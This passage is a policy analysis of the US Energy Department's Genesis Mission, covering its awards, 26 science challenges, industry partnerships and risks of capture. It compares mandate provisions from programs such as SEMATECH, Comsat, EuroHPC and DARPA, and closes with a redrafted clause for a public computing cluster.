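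In October, the Department of Energy announced another 12 large awards, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Universities or national laboratories lead most of them. One went to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to build a detailed computer simulation of SPARC, its demonstration fusion device. The company stands to benefit directly, but the public might also benefit if the work brings fusion power closer, which is one of the Mission's stated aims.

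The research grants are too small to explain the companies' pledges. Even if companies received a full 20% of the $294 million, they would get about $59 million, compared with the $2.4 billion they have promised. They presumably expect to gain more from future customers, hardware sales or working with the laboratories' scientists and data.

The terms for sharing results are less clear. Winning teams get access to the platform, including AI models from industry partners. They must also agree on a plan for "timely and fair access" to their data, according to slides for applicants in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), but the plan can limit sharing. A summary by Govly, a procurement website, mentions unlimited government rights to the data and AI models from the awards. Such rights would let the government use a model without paying again, but would not necessarily stop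 the company that helped build it from selling it too.

The public would gain more direct access if the department released models for anyone to download. In August it asked researchers and companies for advice on building such "open-weight" models (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

### The 26 challenges

The department tried to turn a broad mission into specific work mainly through a list of challenges. Trump had asked for at least 20, in fields including manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy. The secretary was to choose them, and the President's science adviser was to review them. The department published 26 in February 2026.

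The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) promised that each challenge would offer "measurable benefits for the American people", but few of them include a measure. The examples below come from the department's full list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*.

| Challenge | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
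| Nuclear energy | Schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower | None |
| Electric grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and at least 10% better cost and reliability | None |
| Safety paperwork in the nuclear weapons complex | Planning and documentation time cut by more than 50% | None |
| Nuclear waste cleanup | "Significant liability reduction" | 2040 |
| Data centers | No number | None |

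The numbers also lack baselines. A reactor could be built "twice as fast" as the slowest recent American project and still take longer than reactors elsewhere. For the grid, the list sets a target of at least 10% improvement, but the announcement's figure was "up to 10 percent", so an improvement of 3% would meet only the second.

The data center challenge also shows why a priority rule matters. The department wants companies to build data centers faster while keeping electricity affordable for consumers. If a new data center raised local electricity bills, the challenge would not help an official decide whether to slow it down. Several of the Mission's partners run data centers and would have an obvious interest in that decision.

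The funding call also differed from the list. It covered 17 of the challenges and added four topics on the platform's needs, while the agency responsible for nuclear weapons planned to handle the security challenges separately. The only civilian challenge left out aims to make buildings cheaper to construct and run. The department could fund it in another way, but its benefits would be among the easiest for an ordinary household to notice.

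The Institute for Progress, the think tank that had worked on plans for the chip research center, published the most detailed advice about the list in mid-2026. It supported the Mission but wanted fewer priorities, writing that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It also asked the department to decide whether to prioritize solving the challenges or building a platform for scientists in general, since each would require different spending.

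The institute suggested choosing problems where the government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and coordinating the national grid. Each priority should have a result that people can check. If the aim is cheaper electricity, for example, the department should say how much cheaper. Congress should then require progress reports, which would fill a gap in the executive order.

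This is good advice, but it would be politically difficult to follow. The institute found that the challenges came largely from existing projects at the 17 laboratories, so dropping some challenges would disappoint particular laboratories and their members of Congress. It proposed letting current work continue while all the laboratories competed for the new priorities.

In July the White House expanded the Mission with more than $5 billion in federal commitments and new challenges involving more than 15 agencies, according to *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026). In its fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), the Department of Energy also promises a "national milestone cadence" but lists no milestones.

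### The case for working with companies

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, argues that the laboratories do not have enough computing power for it. He told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that the gap between what scientists could use and what they had was "massive" (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The Institute for Progress puts industry's recent spending on AI data centers at more than $100 billion, far more than the department could match.

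Companies lack much of the laboratories' data and equipment. Researchers at Brookhaven trained a physics model on 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider that no company would have had a commercial reason to build. Brookhaven also started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used the data bank to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize.

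AlphaFold is a strong argument for combining public data with private expertise. But the public data it used, from the Protein Data Bank, was open to everyone, including Google's competitors and university scientists. A private agreement that gave one company early access to valuable data would be harder to defend, even if it produced an equally good model. The department needs partners because it is short of computing power, but that shortage doesn't determine what they should receive in return.

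### Congress and the Mission's budget

Most of the Mission's money has come from the department's regular budget, according to the Institute for Progress. This worries some legislators. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, reported that House appropriators supported the Mission but told the department to keep its projects consistent with the original purpose of the programs that fund them.

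Wilkinson (2026) reported in late November, in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the Mission. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work across three offices. Gil said the Mission was "limited by funding" and needed Congress to adopt it as its own. If public money stays short, the department will depend more on its partners' credits, which could give them more influence over what researchers can do.

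### Signs of capture to look for

The department designed the Mission to give companies a say. They sit on the working groups, supply the computers and must be on every large team. This access makes capture possible, but to show that it happened, a critic would need evidence that companies used their access to divert benefits from the Mission's stated goals.

The laboratories may have had more influence than the companies on the first agenda, since many of the challenges grew out of the laboratories' own projects. That would resemble their search for new work after the Cold War, which looked more like drift than capture. The evidence of redirection is stronger, because Trump gave existing programs a new purpose without a new law, and House appropriators wrote their instruction to limit how far he could take this.

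Evidence of capture would be stronger if records showed that a company had pushed for a data standard that only its hardware could meet, or for a policy giving it exclusive rights to a model trained on public data. The allocation of computing time could also be captured. The department expects demand to exceed supply and allocates time separately from research money, possibly on partners' machines, so a supplier could favor some projects after reviewers had chosen the winners on merit.

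Most of the small teams will not reach their six-month review until early 2027. The department will then choose a few for much larger awards, and an auditor could compare the chosen teams with the rejected ones to see whether having a major supplier as a partner improved a project's chances of being chosen.

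## Which mandate provisions held, compared across the programs

President Trump's order for the Genesis Mission does not require anyone to compare the teams that win larger awards with those that lose. In other programs, legislators and officials wrote specific provisions into statutes, contracts or awards so that less would depend on whether someone was willing to check. A provision holds if it still limits what people do when a recipient, a supplier or a new minister would rather ignore it.

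The table compares eight common provisions. Each counterexample is a program that lacked the provision, or had it and got a poor result.

| Provision | Program that had it | What happened | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiaries with a priority rule | EuroHPC, which divides its capacity in half | The EU and its member states each control a fixed share, but members still choose their own users | Comsat's founding law listed goals without ranking them, and officials left poorer countries out of the first Intelsat talks |
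| Milestones with clawback | US chip factory awards | By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, none after its due date | The Commerce Department removed Intel's unmet milestones |
| Matching funds | SEMATECH | Members contributed about half, and paid more after federal money ended | EuroHPC's private partners have struggled to meet their targets |
| Sunset clause | Intelsat's first agreement, which was temporary | Members renegotiated it and reduced the American vote | SEMATECH's five-year funding term ran out with no test for ending support, and Congress continued it |
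| Public seats on the board | Comsat, with three of 15 directors | The company built the network, but the FCC made most of the decisions that protected the public | DARPA had no vote at SEMATECH but won changes by controlling the money |
| Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules | The NAIRR Pilot, which lets some applicants hide proposals from private partners | Those applicants have some protection, but suppliers still sit on the allocation committee | An adviser who helped design Natcast became one of its trustees |
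| Outside audit required by law | EuroHPC and similar EU partnerships | Auditors exposed the shortfall in private money, but it continued | By 1998 GAO had written nearly 30 reports on the US national laboratories, whose missions were still unclear |
| Express statutory authority for the operator | Comsat | It operated under its charter until Congress changed the terms in 2000 | Natcast lost its award after government lawyers found that Congress had not authorized it |

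These programs differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how often each provision works. It is more useful for identifying what each provision depends on to work.

### Beneficiaries, payments and deadlines

Naming beneficiaries gives particular people a claim on the program, and a priority rule determines whose claim officials meet first when there isn't enough for everyone. Founders often provide only one of the two. Britain, for example, guarantees some government units time on its AI supercomputers but does not protect universities if demand exceeds supply. The clearest success came from a regulator, the FCC, which ordered carriers to fill their cables and Comsat's satellites at the same pace and could check compliance by counting circuits.

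Milestones and clawbacks tie public money to results, but both depend on officials who may prefer to renegotiate, as they did with Intel. The Commerce Department also failed to pay a chip-packaging company that kept meeting its milestones, so the terms did not reliably bind either side. A law could require a department to publish its reasons and notify the legislature before changing a milestone. That would also slow sensible changes, such as giving a company more time when its main customer backs out.

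Matching rules make recipients spend their own money, which gives them a reason to choose projects they value. The match is weaker if partners can contribute in kind, because someone then has to estimate the value of their staff time or equipment. The EU set up 11 research partnerships in 2021 with €10 billion, which private partners were to match in cash or in kind, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. SwissCore's *ECA 2022* reported that EuroHPC's private members would miss their target under the EU research program that ran until 2020. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that auditors saw "huge difficulties" with the next target too.

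In *Opinion 01/2026* (2026), the European Court of Auditors welcomed a plan to make partners in a proposed competitiveness fund match the EU's contribution in cash and to stop accepting contributions in kind. Cash is easier to count, but requiring it favors partners with money to spare, as SEMATECH's $1 million minimum did.

A sunset clause forces a program's supporters to make their case again. In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes an AI research consortium modeled on SEMATECH, with a sunset clause that would close it "once its mission is complete". SEMATECH's history suggests that this wording is too vague, because nobody there had agreed on how to tell when the mission was complete. A sunset date needs a test of completion and a default if legislators cannot agree on the result.

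### Boards, conflicts of interest and audits

A public seat on a board gives the government information and a vote. Comsat's three presidential appointees could learn what the company was planning, but the other 12 directors could outvote them. DARPA got a detailed operating plan and a minimum share for outside research from SEMATECH by demanding both before it paid. Control of the money probably gave DARPA more influence than a few votes would have.

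Davies and Vipra recommend that public compute programs bar people from deciding matters in which they have a stake, and make officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have dealt with. They point to financial regulation as a model for these conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules. They also want independent bodies to help manage the programs and allocate computing under published criteria, with members from universities, civil society, and smaller companies as well as large ones.

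Such rules would probably have kept Natcast's designer from becoming a trustee, and so excluded someone who understood the plan well. Universities and campaign groups want things from these programs too, so their representatives would need to follow the same rules as a chip company's.

Audits work only if somebody has to act on their findings. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) covers the EU's research partnerships. The auditors had earlier advised one of these, EuroHPC, to monitor its private members' contributions every year, but the problem with those contributions returned under the next budget. The auditors also found that the proposed competitiveness fund would rely on data from banks and member states without a binding independent check.

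Auditors can count hours, payments and missed deadlines, but capture is harder to audit. ProMarket notes that there is no agreed way to measure it and that too few qualified people could apply such a measure without bias. A legal duty to audit "for capture" would therefore achieve less than a duty to check who received what.

Express legal authority protects an operator from the argument that it should never have existed. A legislature can grant this authority in a sentence or two, although the votes may be hard to find. The authority cannot protect the operator from a later legislature, as Comsat's sale showed.

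### Why later corrections rarely restore the original deal

Leaving out all these provisions and correcting a program only when it goes wrong often fails, for reasons that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast have explained. In 1987 they argued that legislators use procedures to control agencies in advance. According to Shapiro's *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, required procedures make an agency more likely to decide as the "enacting coalition", the politicians who passed its law, would have wanted.

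*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) uses a model to show what happens without such limits. The model has two policy dimensions, but the logic also works with one. Suppose a House, a Senate and a president must all agree on the share of a public computing cluster that universities will receive. Their preferred shares are 80%, 50% and 20%, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own figure.

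Without a law, universities get nothing. The president prefers to give them 20% and will accept anything up to 40%, which is as far from 20% as zero is. The House, Senate and president settle on 35%. If the office running the cluster then gives universities only 25%, the House and Senate object, but the president prefers 25% to 35% and vetoes any correction. The office can choose any share between 20% and 80% without all three agreeing to change it.

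Even a blatant violation does not bring back the original deal. If the office gives universities only 10%, all three want to raise the share. But the president prefers 20% and will accept no more than 30%, because anything higher is further from 20% than the current 10% is. The new law will fall short of the 35% they first agreed on, even though nobody's preferences have changed. (The example ignores veto overrides.) A Congress that wanted stricter terms for companies like Intel would face the same difficulty after a president's own department had relaxed them.

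McCubbins and colleagues suggest giving a program's intended beneficiaries the means to detect and report violations, so that politicians do not have to watch the agency constantly. These "fire alarms", as they call the reports, work only if beneficiaries know that the program is for them and can see what they received. A clause that promises only to serve the public interest gives nobody in particular a reason to complain. The program also needs a remedy for reported violations, since politicians who learn of one may still be unable to agree on a new law.

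Tests of the theory have had mixed results. The theory predicts that procedures such as public comment tilt decisions toward the groups legislators favor. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) examined public comments on a reform of Medicare payments to doctors, and its findings contradicted this prediction. Woods surveyed state administrators and found that where agencies had to analyze costs and benefits, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over rules. The survey measured perceptions, but its result is also the opposite of what the theory predicts.

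Fixed procedures also favor existing arrangements. *Political Origins of APA* (2015) makes this point about the law governing how US agencies make rules. If chipmakers dominated the coalition that founded a program, strict procedures would preserve the chipmakers' bargain. A reply in McNollgast and Rodriguez (2008) makes the related point that Congress's attempts to "stack the deck" for certain interests do not show that it should be allowed to succeed.

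### Preventing capture without having to prove it

Critics who suspect such a bargain face the high standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting that standard, but they question whether anyone has shown that the airlines intended and caused the shift in policy. If the best-known case is still open to doubt, a new program needs protections that work before anyone can prove capture.

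*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, collects many such protections, including public comment, court review, press scrutiny, consumer advocates, independent experts, and staff whose job is to argue against an agency's own view. It also discusses the legal scholar Steven Croley, who thinks that open procedures help weaker groups follow an agency's work and make the agency more independent of legislators. On that view, publishing allocation records is worthwhile even if it does not keep a program close to its founders' wishes.

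The right protection against capture depends on its cause. If officials trade favors with a company, dividing their authority between two offices makes a secret deal harder. But if they rely on the company because they do not understand its technology, dividing authority leaves each office with fewer experts and makes it even more dependent. Public computing programs may be closer to the second case. Suppliers help allocate time on the American pilot partly because they know which jobs their machines can run, so hiring more public engineers might help more than adding another committee.

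Some apparent capture comes from the mandate itself. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the US office that oversaw offshore drilling, and found that voters and elected officials had also pushed it toward the industry. Legislators had given the office aims that could conflict. A rule stating which aim takes priority would help, but a ban on lobbying would not resolve the conflict.

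Moss and Carpenter also offer a way to decide whether to repair a weakened program or abolish it. Let B be its benefits, K its ordinary costs, C the loss from capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make it worth having. Capture is strong if:

B − K − C < η

Suppose a computing program produces benefits worth $100 million, costs $60 million, and must yield at least $10 million in net benefits to be worth keeping. It can lose up to $30 million to capture and still be worth repairing. This loss is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing what the program would have done without the industry's influence.

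### Conditions on public support

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) defines a condition as something a government asks of a subsidized company beyond the activity the subsidy pays for. If a subsidy pays for a chip factory, training workers or sharing the profits would be a condition, but building the factory would not.

Mazzucato and Rodrik classify conditions by the behavior the government wants to change, whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the two sides share risks and rewards, and whether anyone can measure and check compliance. The behavior may be the price and availability of a product, the direction of a company's work, or the sharing or reinvestment of profits. The American chip program had fairly exact terms, including a ban on using awards for share buybacks, but many of its dates were negotiable. Mazzucato and Rodrik also found the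 law unclear about what would happen if an audit uncovered a problem, except under the rules on China.

Davies and Vipra recommend conditions for users of public compute. Programs could require users to publish their research and share the AI models they train, while still allowing commercial products later. This would help other researchers benefit from public machines, but a start-up whose model is its only valuable asset might not apply. Davies and Vipra accept that strict terms could deter useful work, and they leave each program to decide how strict its terms should be.

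They also want governments to buy in ways that widen the choice of suppliers. A public facility could reserve part of its capacity for testing hardware from smaller companies and buy modular systems that follow common standards, although too many different systems would make the facility harder to run. Regulators could also require dominant companies to give fair access to essential software such as Nvidia's CUDA.

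Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and the NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* adds that badly designed social conditions can make companies reluctant to take part. Reid describes menus that let companies choose how to comply, but there is little evidence yet on how well these menus work, and they give officials more kinds of compliance to check.

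Checking compliance takes capable officials. Italy attached conditions to regional subsidies under a 1992 law, but Venugopalan writes that political favoritism and, in some cases, organized crime undermined the conditions. He concludes from Mazzucato and Rodrik's cases that conditions work when they are clear and officials monitor and enforce them. The cases are weak evidence for this, since Mazzucato and Rodrik did not choose them at random or try to measure the conditions' effects.

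They also discuss the worry that negotiating conditions brings officials too close to companies. They answer it with the sociologist Peter Evans's idea of "embedded autonomy", in which a government knows an industry well but is independent enough to discipline it. South Korea and Taiwan came close to this in the 1960s, when they tied cheap credit and tax breaks to export targets. Exports were a good measure because a company had to persuade foreign customers to buy its products. A developer of AI for public hospitals may have no comparable outside test.

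### Public funding and political control

rebuilding.tech argues that successful chip consortia avoided industry capture because they relied heavily on public funding for their first decade. Its main example is Imec in Belgium, which received more than half its money from the Flemish government during that time. It concludes that Congress should have promised the American chip research center another five years of funding.

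Public funding could plausibly protect a consortium from capture, because one that does not need its members' fees can refuse their requests. But SEMATECH received about half its money from the government for most of a decade, and its members still chose the research. The share of public money may matter less than who decides how to spend it. Imec's success also does not prove that its funding prevented capture, since it might have stayed independent for other reasons, such as its rules for sharing inventions, which were open for early research and stricter for mature technology.

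Long-term funding also limits what later governments can do, which was Commerce Secretary Lutnick's complaint about Natcast's ten-year agreement. A better contract might have let the government leave for any published reason, after giving a year's notice and paying for work already under way. Voters could still change direction, but a sudden change would cost more.

Davies and Vipra propose a similar compromise. Governments would set funding and targets for ten years but keep purchases flexible. They would review the technology every year and the whole strategy every three to five years. This would help managers plan, though the next budget could still cut the promised funding.

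### DARPA's broad mission and narrow tests

A precise but wrong goal can be as harmful as a vague one. The EU's 20% target for chips had little connection to what European factories could make, and the European Court of Auditors found that EU industrial targets were often arbitrary and frequently unmet. Most indicators for the proposed competitiveness fund count outputs, such as the number of companies it supports. An official could raise that number by giving smaller grants to more companies.

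Fixed plans can also block useful corrections, such as SEMATECH's move to equipment suppliers. Mazzucato and Rodrik recommend fixing the goal and leaving the method open, as the Apollo program did with its deadline for reaching the moon. That approach would have allowed SEMATECH's move, because better equipment was another way to improve American chipmaking.

DARPA combines a broad mission with specific tests for each project. *ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019) quotes its purpose as to "prevent technological surprise", which could justify almost anything. Program managers, who usually stay for only three to five years, turn that purpose into particular problems. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, left them a list of questions to ask about any proposal, including what the project is trying to do, who would care if it succeeded, and what the "midterm and final exams" would be.

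*Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, identifies two main features of this model: a flexible organization, and managers with the authority to design programs, choose projects and actively manage them. Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, also credits the managers' power, according to IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022). She had an interest in praising her former agency, but her explanation is reasonable because the person who understands the research can move its money without waiting for a committee.

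DARPA is vague about its mission but much more specific about its projects. This fits Chun and Rainey's finding that federal agencies with unclear instructions and measures tended to perform worse, while those with hard-to-understand missions did not.

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, shows in more detail how the tests work. The law exempted it from many federal rules and gave it autonomy within the department. Staff agree on technical and commercial milestones with each team, pay in stages, visit the work, and can withdraw funding if a project falls behind. In one program, ARPA-E sought new ways to store electricity at $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, and it used the figure again in later programs.

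By September 2021, ARPA-E had given $3 billion to 1,294 projects, with 43% of the money going to universities and 14% to large companies. Mazzucato and Rodrik report that 185 projects had attracted more than $9.87 billion in private funding by early 2022. That is about one project in seven, which is respectable for risky research, but investors might have funded some of them anyway. Private investment also shows only that a project may be profitable, not that the public gained.

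Hiring managers for limited terms creates a risk of capture. rebuilding.tech proposed that the chip research center hire managers from industry and universities on this basis to keep its research free of industry bias. But a manager with a three-year term will soon need another job, and the companies in the program are likely employers. A strict cooling-off rule would reduce the temptation to favor them, but it would also make experts less willing to join.

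The model also does not suit every program. Azoulay and colleagues recommend it for early-stage technologies, where progress is still slow but could soon speed up. Managers can stop a failing battery project without much harm to anyone else, but hundreds of users need reliable access to a public computing service and cannot plan their work if a manager may cancel the service at any time.

The broad missions that DARPA's designers favored have spread to other programs. When Eric Lander, then President Biden's science adviser, proposed a health agency on the DARPA model in 2021, his draft called for "pivotal investments in breakthrough technologies". The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported that the agency would also have limited terms for its director and freedom to stop funding projects quickly. Without these provisions, the draft would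 have been little more precise than the AI strategies that promise to serve the public.

### Redrafting a vague clause

Suppose a legislature created the hypothetical 1,000-chip cluster "to advance AI in the public interest". The version below replaces that phrase with five provisions but lets the operator choose the chips, suppliers and research subjects, so the program can adapt to new technology.

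| Part | New wording | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The program provides computing for AI research by universities, public bodies and nonprofits ("public users"), and by companies with fewer than 50 employees. | Larger companies lose access even for useful work, and the bill may lose their support. |
| Measure | Public users receive at least 40% of each year's chip-hours if they request that much. Every three years, an independent evaluator compares the results of accepted and rejected applicants. | Evaluation takes time and money, and the operator may favor projects that will finish before the evaluator arrives. |
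| Priority rule | The operator fills public users' requests up to 40% of capacity, then small companies' requests, then other requests from public users. Companies may use reserved hours that no public user has requested 14 days ahead. | A start-up with an excellent project may have to wait behind an ordinary academic one. |
| Reporting duty | Every three months, the operator publishes the hours each group requested, received and used, with figures on rejections, waiting times and abandoned applications. The national auditor may inspect the logs. | The operator needs more staff, and applicants lose some privacy. |
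| Remedy | If the operator turns away eligible public users while they are below 40%, it owes them the missing hours the next year. After a second such year, the funder withholds $2 for each missing hour. Only the legislature may waive these penalties. | Small companies lose hours because of the operator's mistake, and a legislature may be slow to grant a waiver in an emergency. |

The cluster reserves 3.504 million chip-hours a year for public users. If they request half the cluster's capacity and the operator provides only 35% of capacity, it falls 438,000 hours short of the reserve. The operator must add those hours to the next year's reserve, raising it to 3.942 million, or 45% of capacity. If it falls short by the same amount again, it also loses $876,000.

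If public users request only 5% of the hours, the operator can release the rest to small companies without breaking the rule. That keeps expensive chips from sitting idle, but it gives an operator that prefers company users a reason to discourage academics from applying, for example with an application form that few of them finish. An auditor who saw a sudden rise in abandoned applications would know to check the form.
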